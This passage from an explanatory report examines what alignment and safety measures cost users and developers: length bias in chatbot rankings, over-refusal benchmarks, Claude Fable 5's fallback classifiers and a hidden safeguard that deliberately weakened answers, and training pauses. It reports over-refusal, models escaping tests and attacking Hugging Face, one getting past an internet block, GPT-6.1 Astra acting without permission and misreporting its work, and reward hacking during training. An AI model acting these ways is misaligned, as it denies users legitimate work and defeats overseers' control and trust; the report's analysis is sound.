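Here, s is the strength of each model, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in some feature f, such as length, and γ_f is how much that feature matters. For length, Δ_f is the difference divided by the total length of both answers, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

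Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Presentation is still associated with winning in more recent votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, a ranking site run by the French government. Their figures imply that if two answers differed only by one standard deviation in the amount of bold text, the one with more would win 52.6% of the time. With a one-standard-deviation difference in length instead, the longer answer would win 52.0% of the time, and with one in vocabulary, the more varied answer would win 53.9%.

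These advantages are small in a single vote, but adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. The site's operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some visitors may not read both answers carefully.

However, an adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a better guide to usefulness. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and removing the effect of length would then also remove credit for some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted version measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

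*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an automatic judge would prefer if both were equally long. This adjustment raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But length also affects votes on Chatbot Arena, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the benchmark became a better measure of usefulness.

Developers can also build a model to do well in a ranking such as Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, its operators said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference without making this clear enough. The operators changed their rules afterwards.

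### What a longer answer costs a worker

A visitor to a ranking site votes once and leaves, while an employee may read chatbot answers all day. Suppose she reads 240 words a minute and asks 40 questions a day. If her chatbot's answers grow from 150 words to 450, each takes another 75 seconds to read, which adds 50 minutes of reading a day.

The extra detail could still save time by answering her next question in advance. If typing a follow-up and reading the reply takes two minutes, the longer answers save time overall only if they prevent a follow-up more than 62% of the time. A novice learning a new system might benefit that often, but an expert who wanted one figure probably wouldn't. Votes can't show whether the longer answers save time, because they don't record how long people spent reading or what they did next.

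### Better judges

One remedy is to use judges who know the subject. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then checked whether practising lawyers who assessed them could recover the intended order.

Comparing two documents worked much better than scoring each against a list of criteria. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for scores, and comparisons took less than half as long. Expert preferences can therefore be a good guide to quality once a developer combines enough of them, but a single comparison matched the intended order only about 67% of the time.

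The researchers estimated that the lawyers' time was worth about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. At that rate, collecting 100,000 judgements, the number in Gao and colleagues' simulation, would cost about $1.6 million. The experiment didn't test whether lawyers would catch mistakes in documents from a model trained to win their approval.

Developers can instead give judges more help, such as another model's criticism of an answer. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading mistakes. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal state. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

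Larger reward models may help too. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that scaling up preference models gradually reduces their bias towards longer answers, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. Collecting fresh judgements during training should also help, because it corrects the reward model on the kinds of answer the chatbot now writes. If a developer does this in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of b·d·log k in the gold score. They had not tested this prediction, and new judgements from people with the same blind spots wouldn't correct the mistakes those blind spots cause.

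### Rewards that depend on a check

When a program can check an answer, the developer can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues tried this as a comparison, and correctness improved. Wrong answers also misled people far less often than they did after training on the flawed rewards.

But the check has to cover what the user needs. Passing two easy tests is also a checkable result, and rewarding it produced the misleading programs. One of those programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3%, yet its error was easier for the judge to find because the code was clearer.

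Checkable rewards don't seem to fix sycophancy either. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both finished training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Yang, Zehr and colleagues' figures, sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons, although three of the rises were 1.5 points or less. This isn't surprising, since rewarding correct sums doesn't train a model to disagree with a user about politics. The researchers recommend selecting better data at every stage, especially for instruction tuning, where they found the training examples most strongly associated with sycophancy. They haven't shown that this would work, and their models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

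### Judging the finished work

Developers can also measure what happened after the user read the answer. The customer support assistant described earlier learned partly from conversations labelled by outcome, so its training used more than people's opinions of a reply. This matters because users can misjudge their own results, as did the experienced programmers who felt faster with AI tools but worked more slowly.

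Suppose an update raises the share of answers that users approve from 60% to 62%, but lowers the share of problems that stay solved for a week from 80% to 79%. To have an 80% chance of detecting each change, a developer would need about 9,300 conversations with each version for approval and about 25,600 for solved problems. A company the size of OpenAI could collect that many conversations quickly. It would have more trouble finding out whether a problem stayed solved, because many users fix a bad answer somewhere else and never report it.

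## What do refusals and safety filters cost users?

Most users lose very little to refusals and safety filters, which rarely affect ordinary requests. But a biologist or a security engineer can lose much of what a model could do for them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions but blocked almost all questions about biology. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model, known as a fallback, removes much of the loss. These losses are separate from the safety tax on reasoning.

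### Why a lower threshold blocks more harmless work

A safety classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A typical classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, because the two groups' scores overlap. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon may both ask how to grow the same virus.

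These invented figures show the trade-off for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 90 | 500 | 85% |
| Low threshold | 98 | 3,000 | 97% |
| Low threshold, better classifier | 98 | 600 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 2,500 more harmless ones. Harmful requests are so rare that most blocked requests are harmless even with the high threshold, which blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. The only way to reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other is to build a classifier that tells the two groups apart more accurately, as the last row shows.

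Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

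Safety fine-tuning can also make models refuse harmless requests, even without a classifier. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and found that several leading models of the time refused many of them. The paper suggests that the models had become too sensitive to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how to "blow up a balloon", while another called such questions "not meaningful" and didn't answer. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, altered this behaviour but didn't reliably fix it.

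*OR-Bench* (2024) generates test prompts automatically, which allows a much larger set. It counts a response as an over-refusal if the model declines to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. In one borderline prompt, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods so that they can look out for them.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in a test that a model refuses. It depends heavily on how suspicious the prompts look, so rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score of zero, so researchers also need to test models on harmful requests.

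In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports both results for single requests, written in seven languages and covering 16 areas of its usage policy:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
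| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% | 97.71% | 98.29% |

On Claude.ai, the company's own chat service, the models receive a system prompt. With this prompt, Fable 5 refused about one harmless request in 200 instead of one in 10,000, while its rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.1% to 1.5%. Changing a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off.

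All these over-refusal rates are below 1%, but Anthropic wrote the tests and ran them on its own models. The averages also cover a wide range of sensitive subjects, so they can hide a much higher rate in one specialist field. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen genetic sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused to examine one at all:

| Model | Refused a toxin sequence | Refused a harmless sequence |
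|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused far fewer of those but nearly as many toxins, so it was much better at telling the two apart. Haiku 4.5 examined everything, but it was useless as a screen because it allowed every toxin through. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, for supposedly containing invalid codes. Even refusals of toxin sequences are a problem for a company that checks orders of synthetic DNA, since those are the orders it most needs to examine.

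### Partial answers instead of refusals

A developer can reduce how much help users lose to a model's caution by training it to give the safe part of an answer. OpenAI calls this safe completion. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to help fully if it judges a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. That works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, because the model usually can't tell which purpose the user has.

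*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that depends on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The reward penalises an unsafe answer in proportion to the harm it could do. It also rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

A driver might ask a chatbot how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. With invented scores, full instructions might earn 5 points for helpfulness and lose 7 for potential harm, for a total of −2. A refusal would score 0. An answer that explains how thieves relay the key's signal and how to block it, but not how to build the equipment, might earn 3 points and lose none. Training would favour this last answer, which helps the driver and adds little to what a thief could do.

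OpenAI tested this in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which had the new training, with its older model o3. The new approach improved safety on dual-use prompts and made the remaining failures less severe. OpenAI reports that it also substantially increased helpfulness, and that people and automated graders consistently preferred it to refusal training. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the model comparison, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

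Other developers and researchers are taking a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain a refusal and offer safer alternatives. Its own method changes only how constructive the reply is, not what the model refuses. Anthropic, for example, tells Fable 5 in its system prompt to withhold specific doses of illegal drugs but still give information that could save a life in an emergency.

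### The cost of running classifiers

Classifiers use computing power, which the developer has to pay for and may pass on to customers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, estimates this cost from 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges on Claude.ai, using the average length of the requests and answers to calculate how much text each classifier would read and write. A chatbot that reasons about every exchange before judging it has to write extra text each time, whereas the classifier that Anthropic trained to check answers outputs only a score. The paper concludes that the added cost on real traffic was not significant.

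A newer design avoids running a full classifier on most requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the version that protects Claude Opus 5. A small detector called a probe uses numbers that the model has already computed while processing a request. If the probe flags the exchange as suspicious, a second model evaluates both the request and the answer.

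Running a full classifier only on requests that a probe flags can save a lot of money. Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate and the classifier costs another 0.2 cents. Running the classifier on every request adds 20% to the bill. If the probe costs almost nothing and flags 5% of requests, running the classifier only on those adds 1%. The classifier can also reduce false positives. If it clears nine out of ten harmless requests that the probe flags, the system blocks at most 0.5% of harmless requests instead of 5%. But the classifier can't catch a harmful request that the probe misses, so the probe needs a low threshold.

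The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its own memory. An engineer who asks an agent to tidy a folder could therefore trigger a fallback just because one file in it discusses a computer virus.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, would answer the flagged requests, and users would see a notice each time.

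Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It diverted most biology and chemistry requests, harmful or not, because it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough. The company argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone else.

How much customers lost also depended on how they used Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got a refusal, with a category giving the reason, unless they had turned on the fallback or written their own.

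Complaints appeared within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the model would refuse to help people working on cancer. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that the cybersecurity and biology filters seemed "quite sensitive", judging by the examples users were posting online.

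These complaints are anecdotes and can't show how often the filters blocked harmless work, because people whose requests go through have little reason to post about it. Anthropic's statements are better evidence for biology, where the company has confirmed that it blocked almost everything. For security work, one outside company tested very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found that they blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

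### Which limits were hidden

Fable 5 also had a fourth safeguard, which users couldn't see. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Anthropic was concerned about helping other companies speed up AI development without adequate safety measures.

Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic had hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) described the invisible safeguards as measures against distillation, while Goldman described them as limits on frontier AI development. The launch-day system card confirms Goldman's account. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it says users would be able to see the interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but not those for frontier model development. The launch announcement also lists distillation among the visible fallbacks.

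When the hidden safeguard detected such work, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal state or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

A hidden limit can harm a user more than an open refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can try another model straight away. If she gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may spend days building on it or conclude that her idea doesn't work. Hidden limits also affect people they don't target, since any researcher who gets a poor answer about machine learning has to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened.

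Anthropic apologised within two days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted by Willison, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Anthropic said flagged requests about frontier model development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The system card's list of changes for 11 June confirms that Anthropic replaced the safeguard on frontier model development.

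### What independent testers found

Fable 5's safeguards made the model hard to test because each evaluator had to decide how to score refused questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, compares the evaluators' results. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

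| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. These refusals were false positives, because exam questions of this kind are not attempts to build a weapon. A fallback can recover this loss, since Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions worth all of those points.

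A fallback hurts performance more when the task is hard enough to need the stronger model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards handed 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. This seems to have removed about 70% of Fable 5's advantage over that model, although with 445 attempts per model some of the gap could be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, the safeguards made almost no difference, with Mythos 5 scoring 80.3% and Fable 5 scoring 80%.

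On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 declined about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 took them over. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on the ones Opus 4.8 took over. This gap doesn't show how much switching models affected the pass rate, because the declined tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder.

### How a small average becomes a large loss

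An average can mislead, as an invented example shows. Classifiers flag 40 of 1,000 chatbot sessions (4%), and 36 of those 40 (90%) are harmless. If the system refuses, users lose the value of the 36 harmless sessions. If it falls back to a model whose help is worth 80% as much, they lose a fifth of that value, equivalent to 7.2 sessions.

Now suppose that biologists account for 50 of the 1,000 sessions and for 30 of the 36 harmless sessions that the classifiers flag:

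| | Sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Value lost with refusals | Value lost with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Biologists | 50 | 30 | 60% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A company could truthfully say that its filters don't affect 96% of sessions, even though the biologists lose more than half the product's value if it refuses their requests. Falling back to a weaker model helps them a great deal, but only if that model can do most of their work. If they chose the new model for problems the old one couldn't solve, the old model's answers might be worth only 30% as much, and the biologists would still lose 42% of the product's value.

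The example assumes that every session is equally valuable and that a flag affects the whole session. A flag might affect only one question out of twenty, and the user might be able to reword that question in a minute. A flag in the middle of a long automated task could do more damage, especially if nobody notices that a weaker model has taken over. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

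The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguard. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of all traffic, all of it from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations send an average amount of traffic, then it affects about 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller, but it could still be large for a team that works almost entirely on tasks the safeguard affects.

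None of these sources measures lost productivity. Anthropic counts sessions and fallbacks, and the independent testers count correct answers, so their figures can't show how many hours a biologist lost or whether she used another model instead.

### Changes to the filters after launch

The filters soon became stricter in one respect. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

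Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of this gap in the safeguards.

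In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain a biology lesson. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The remaining 15% of fallbacks therefore probably affect mostly the people who would gain most from the stronger model.

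Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter in Fable 5.1, released in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The figure therefore doesn't show that the classifier became 60% more accurate.

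The remaining filters reduce what the public version can do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of programming tasks, the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two have the same weights, so any part of the five-point difference that isn't due to chance comes from the safeguards.

### Vetted access for professionals

A developer can loosen a filter only for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Members get versions of its models with fewer restrictions in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place. A vetted biologist could therefore get help from Mythos 5.1 with designing a protein but not with attacking a computer network.

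Vetting lets the developer use information that a classifier doesn't have. The same question about a virus is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, so the developer can allow it only from the laboratory. But professionals have to apply and wait, and some won't qualify. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A student or an independent researcher may find it harder than a large company to prove a legitimate purpose.

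The arrangement has continued with later models. *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of Anthropic's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and that affected teams can apply for vetted access. As Anthropic releases stronger models, users lose more capability with each fallback to Opus 4.8 than they did when Fable 5 launched.

OpenAI has made a similar trade-off with GPT-6 Astra, whose extra checks can interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI also seems to offer specialised security abilities in a separate model, since Anthropic's comparison of competing models uses GPT-6 Astra's scores for coding and science but GPT-6 Cyber's for a cybersecurity test.

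Safety monitoring can also exclude customers. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on the model because Anthropic would have kept its private questions. A law firm or hospital with strict rules about client data might also have been unable to use the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible customers opt out of this storage while it builds a system that keeps the data on customers' own servers.

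Vetted access could also let researchers measure how much filters reduce productivity. Places in the life sciences programme are limited, so Anthropic could choose at random which qualified applicants to admit first. Researchers could then compare how much work the admitted applicants and those still waiting completed over the following months.

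## How do the costs and benefits compare for a developer?

A developer spends little on training a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, compared with the value this training adds to the product. Individual safeguards are harder to justify commercially, because the developer and its customers pay for them while much of the benefit goes to other people. A safeguard can therefore benefit society overall and still lose money for the company that installs it.

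Developers publish few figures on costs or benefits. The most detailed breakdown of costs dates from 2022, and the companies that paused training in 2026 described the delays but did not say how much they cost.

### Computing power

Instruction tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, and RLHF took another 60. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in one day at a million billion operations a second. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two later stages added about 1.8%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model, at least for the tasks their customers brought. Türkoğlu points out that these figures don't include the cost of collecting human labels.

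The share is larger today. DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model, released in late 2025, used more than a tenth as much computation as pre-training. But much of modern post-training computation goes to reinforcement learning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which developers would want even if they didn't care about people's preferences or safety. The leading American companies don't publish how they divide the total.

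Monitoring models during training has become a separate expense, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Like the filter on Claude Opus 5, the system works in stages. Small detectors pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If these can't rule out a serious breach, they page the staff, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the work.

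The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it now monitors. At 20%, monitoring would raise OpenAI's computing bill by 2% if the monitored work made up a tenth of the bill, and by 10% if it made up half.

### Human judgements

OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000 more. The 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning needed no human labels. If each answer took 20 minutes to write, each ranking took ten minutes, and contractors earned $20 an hour, the whole collection would take about 9,800 hours and cost about $200,000. If specialists did the rankings at $300 an hour, the rankings alone would cost $1.65 million, which is still small for a company that trains frontier models.

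Even so, OpenAI economised. Ouyang and colleagues say that only one contractor labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons", although two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A simple calculation gives an idea of what this saved and lost. If each labeller independently picks the group's favourite with probability p, two of them agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad\text{so } p\approx 0.84$$

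A majority vote of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time, so tripling the labelling bill would cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%. A developer with a fixed budget may still prefer to collect one label each on three times as many prompts, because the reward model averages over labelling errors but can't learn about requests missing from its training data.

### Staff and delay

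In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 150 of them cost about $19 million for three months, not counting the features they would have built.

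Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers these moves alongside the pauses that followed that summer's security incidents, but Anthropic says the effort began in April, before the incidents.

The year's interruptions also slowed research directly. Several concerned reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks, each with its own scoring, that a model trains on.

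| Company | When in 2026 | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Training run for Mythos Preview, returned to an earlier state | Three days of training undone |
| Anthropic | April | All changes to environments used in its main training | About a month |
| Anthropic | Summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
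| OpenAI | From 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the July incident in which its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also held back its largest planned training run. But OpenAI later noted that the pause had not halted all research, and some work resumed under stricter controls.

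OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October.

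OpenAI lost time during the pause, but it also found previously unknown flaws by setting teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. A pause that prevents another attack like the one on Hugging Face also benefits the developer, though nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen.

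Most of this spending was on containing and monitoring models during development, and little of it was on safety fine-tuning. It counts as a safety cost for the developer, but quoting it as the cost of training a chatbot to refuse requests would be wrong.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The largest commercial delay came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely, and misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

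The new model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a model that persisted and one that stayed within limits. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says the company will still train the same underlying model further for later releases.

If a hypothetical new model would add $2 billion a year to a company's profit, each day's delay would cost about $5.5 million. An eleven-day delay would cost $60 million, and a two-week delay would cost $77 million, nearly 400 times the $200,000 estimate for InstructGPT's labels. A training pause costs less if the release was waiting for something else anyway or if the idle chips can do other work, and more if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

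Delay is therefore probably the largest of these costs for a leading developer, and the hardest for an outsider to estimate. The comparison is even harder for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI might have lost customers if it had sold an assistant that misreports its own actions.

### Did this training make chatbots marketable?

Supporters of preference training can point to the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 impressed programmers and researchers in 2020 but never reached a mass audience. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, gained a million users within five days of its release on 30 November 2022. Two weeks earlier, Meta had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers without RLHF. Meta withdrew the public demo within three days, after scientists complained that the model produced confident but false text.

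The three products differed in much more than preference training. ChatGPT was free and open to almost anyone, while for most of the InstructGPT project OpenAI chose users of its paid programming interface from a waiting list. ChatGPT also had a simple chat window and ran on a better underlying model than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had sold instruction-tuned models through the programming interface for most of 2022 without attracting anything like ChatGPT's audience, so tuning alone can't have been enough to attract it.

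Tuning may still have been necessary for ChatGPT's success, because a chat window is of little use if the model answers a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues mention that customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 models, so the contractors had to write the earliest training prompts. People had adapted their requests to what a base model could do. Once the model could follow instructions, a chat window made sense, and free access let millions try it. Because these factors worked together, ChatGPT's success can't be divided into a percentage for each.

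Galactica is weaker evidence, because either its lack of RLHF or Meta's choice of audience could explain why it was withdrawn. ChatGPT also made up facts, but it kept its users. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientific work, where an invented reference does more damage than in casual use, and scientists were unusually well placed to catch the errors.

None of this is strong evidence about refusals, because InstructGPT was trained largely for helpfulness, which guarantees little safety. In a test of toxic language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Helpfulness training made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to write things a company wouldn't want under its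 name. The easier a model is to direct, the more a developer needs another way to handle bad requests before releasing it to the public.

### When weak safeguards cost a market

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after xAI restricted the feature. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

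The cost of such a block depends on who imposes it and how long it lasts. For a service worth $10 billion a year, a one-month block in countries that provide 2% of its value costs about $17 million, while a year-long block in a region that provides 20% costs $2 billion. A company that looked only at the first figure might decide to risk a block.

The Grok case concerned images and had little to do with how a chatbot answers office workers. The blocks show that governments will close a market over missing safeguards, but they don't prove that xAI lost money overall, since looser rules may also have attracted some users. American authorities can close a market too. Export controls cut off all of Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

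### Can safety work raise a product's value?

Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a technique invented to make models behave as intended may make them so much more useful that companies adopt it for profit. The standard example is RLHF, which grew out of alignment research. The leading developers use it or a similar method because a plain base model would not sell as an assistant. If more such techniques exist, competition would encourage developers to adopt them.

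Critics reply that this result depends on what the tuned model is compared with. Helpfulness training makes a model more useful than the base model, but a refusal or a filter has to be compared with a helpful-only model, whose raters were told to ignore harmlessness and reward only useful answers. With such a model, ordinary users would probably lose nothing and would run into fewer refusals. The success of RLHF as a whole therefore doesn't show that each safeguard in it is worthwhile for the developer.

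There is also an opportunity cost. Suppose $10 million spent on making a model more honest adds $15 million to its value, while the same sum spent on programming skill adds $30 million. Honesty training returns more than it costs, so its tax is negative compared with doing nothing. But a company that can afford only one of the two gives up $15 million by choosing honesty.

The reply is right about safeguards in general, but some safety work beyond ordinary helpfulness training does seem to improve the product. One example is stopping reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task. During training, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and piling up caveats to score well on honesty. A paying programmer wouldn't want either habit, and Anthropic undid three days of training in February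 because of them.

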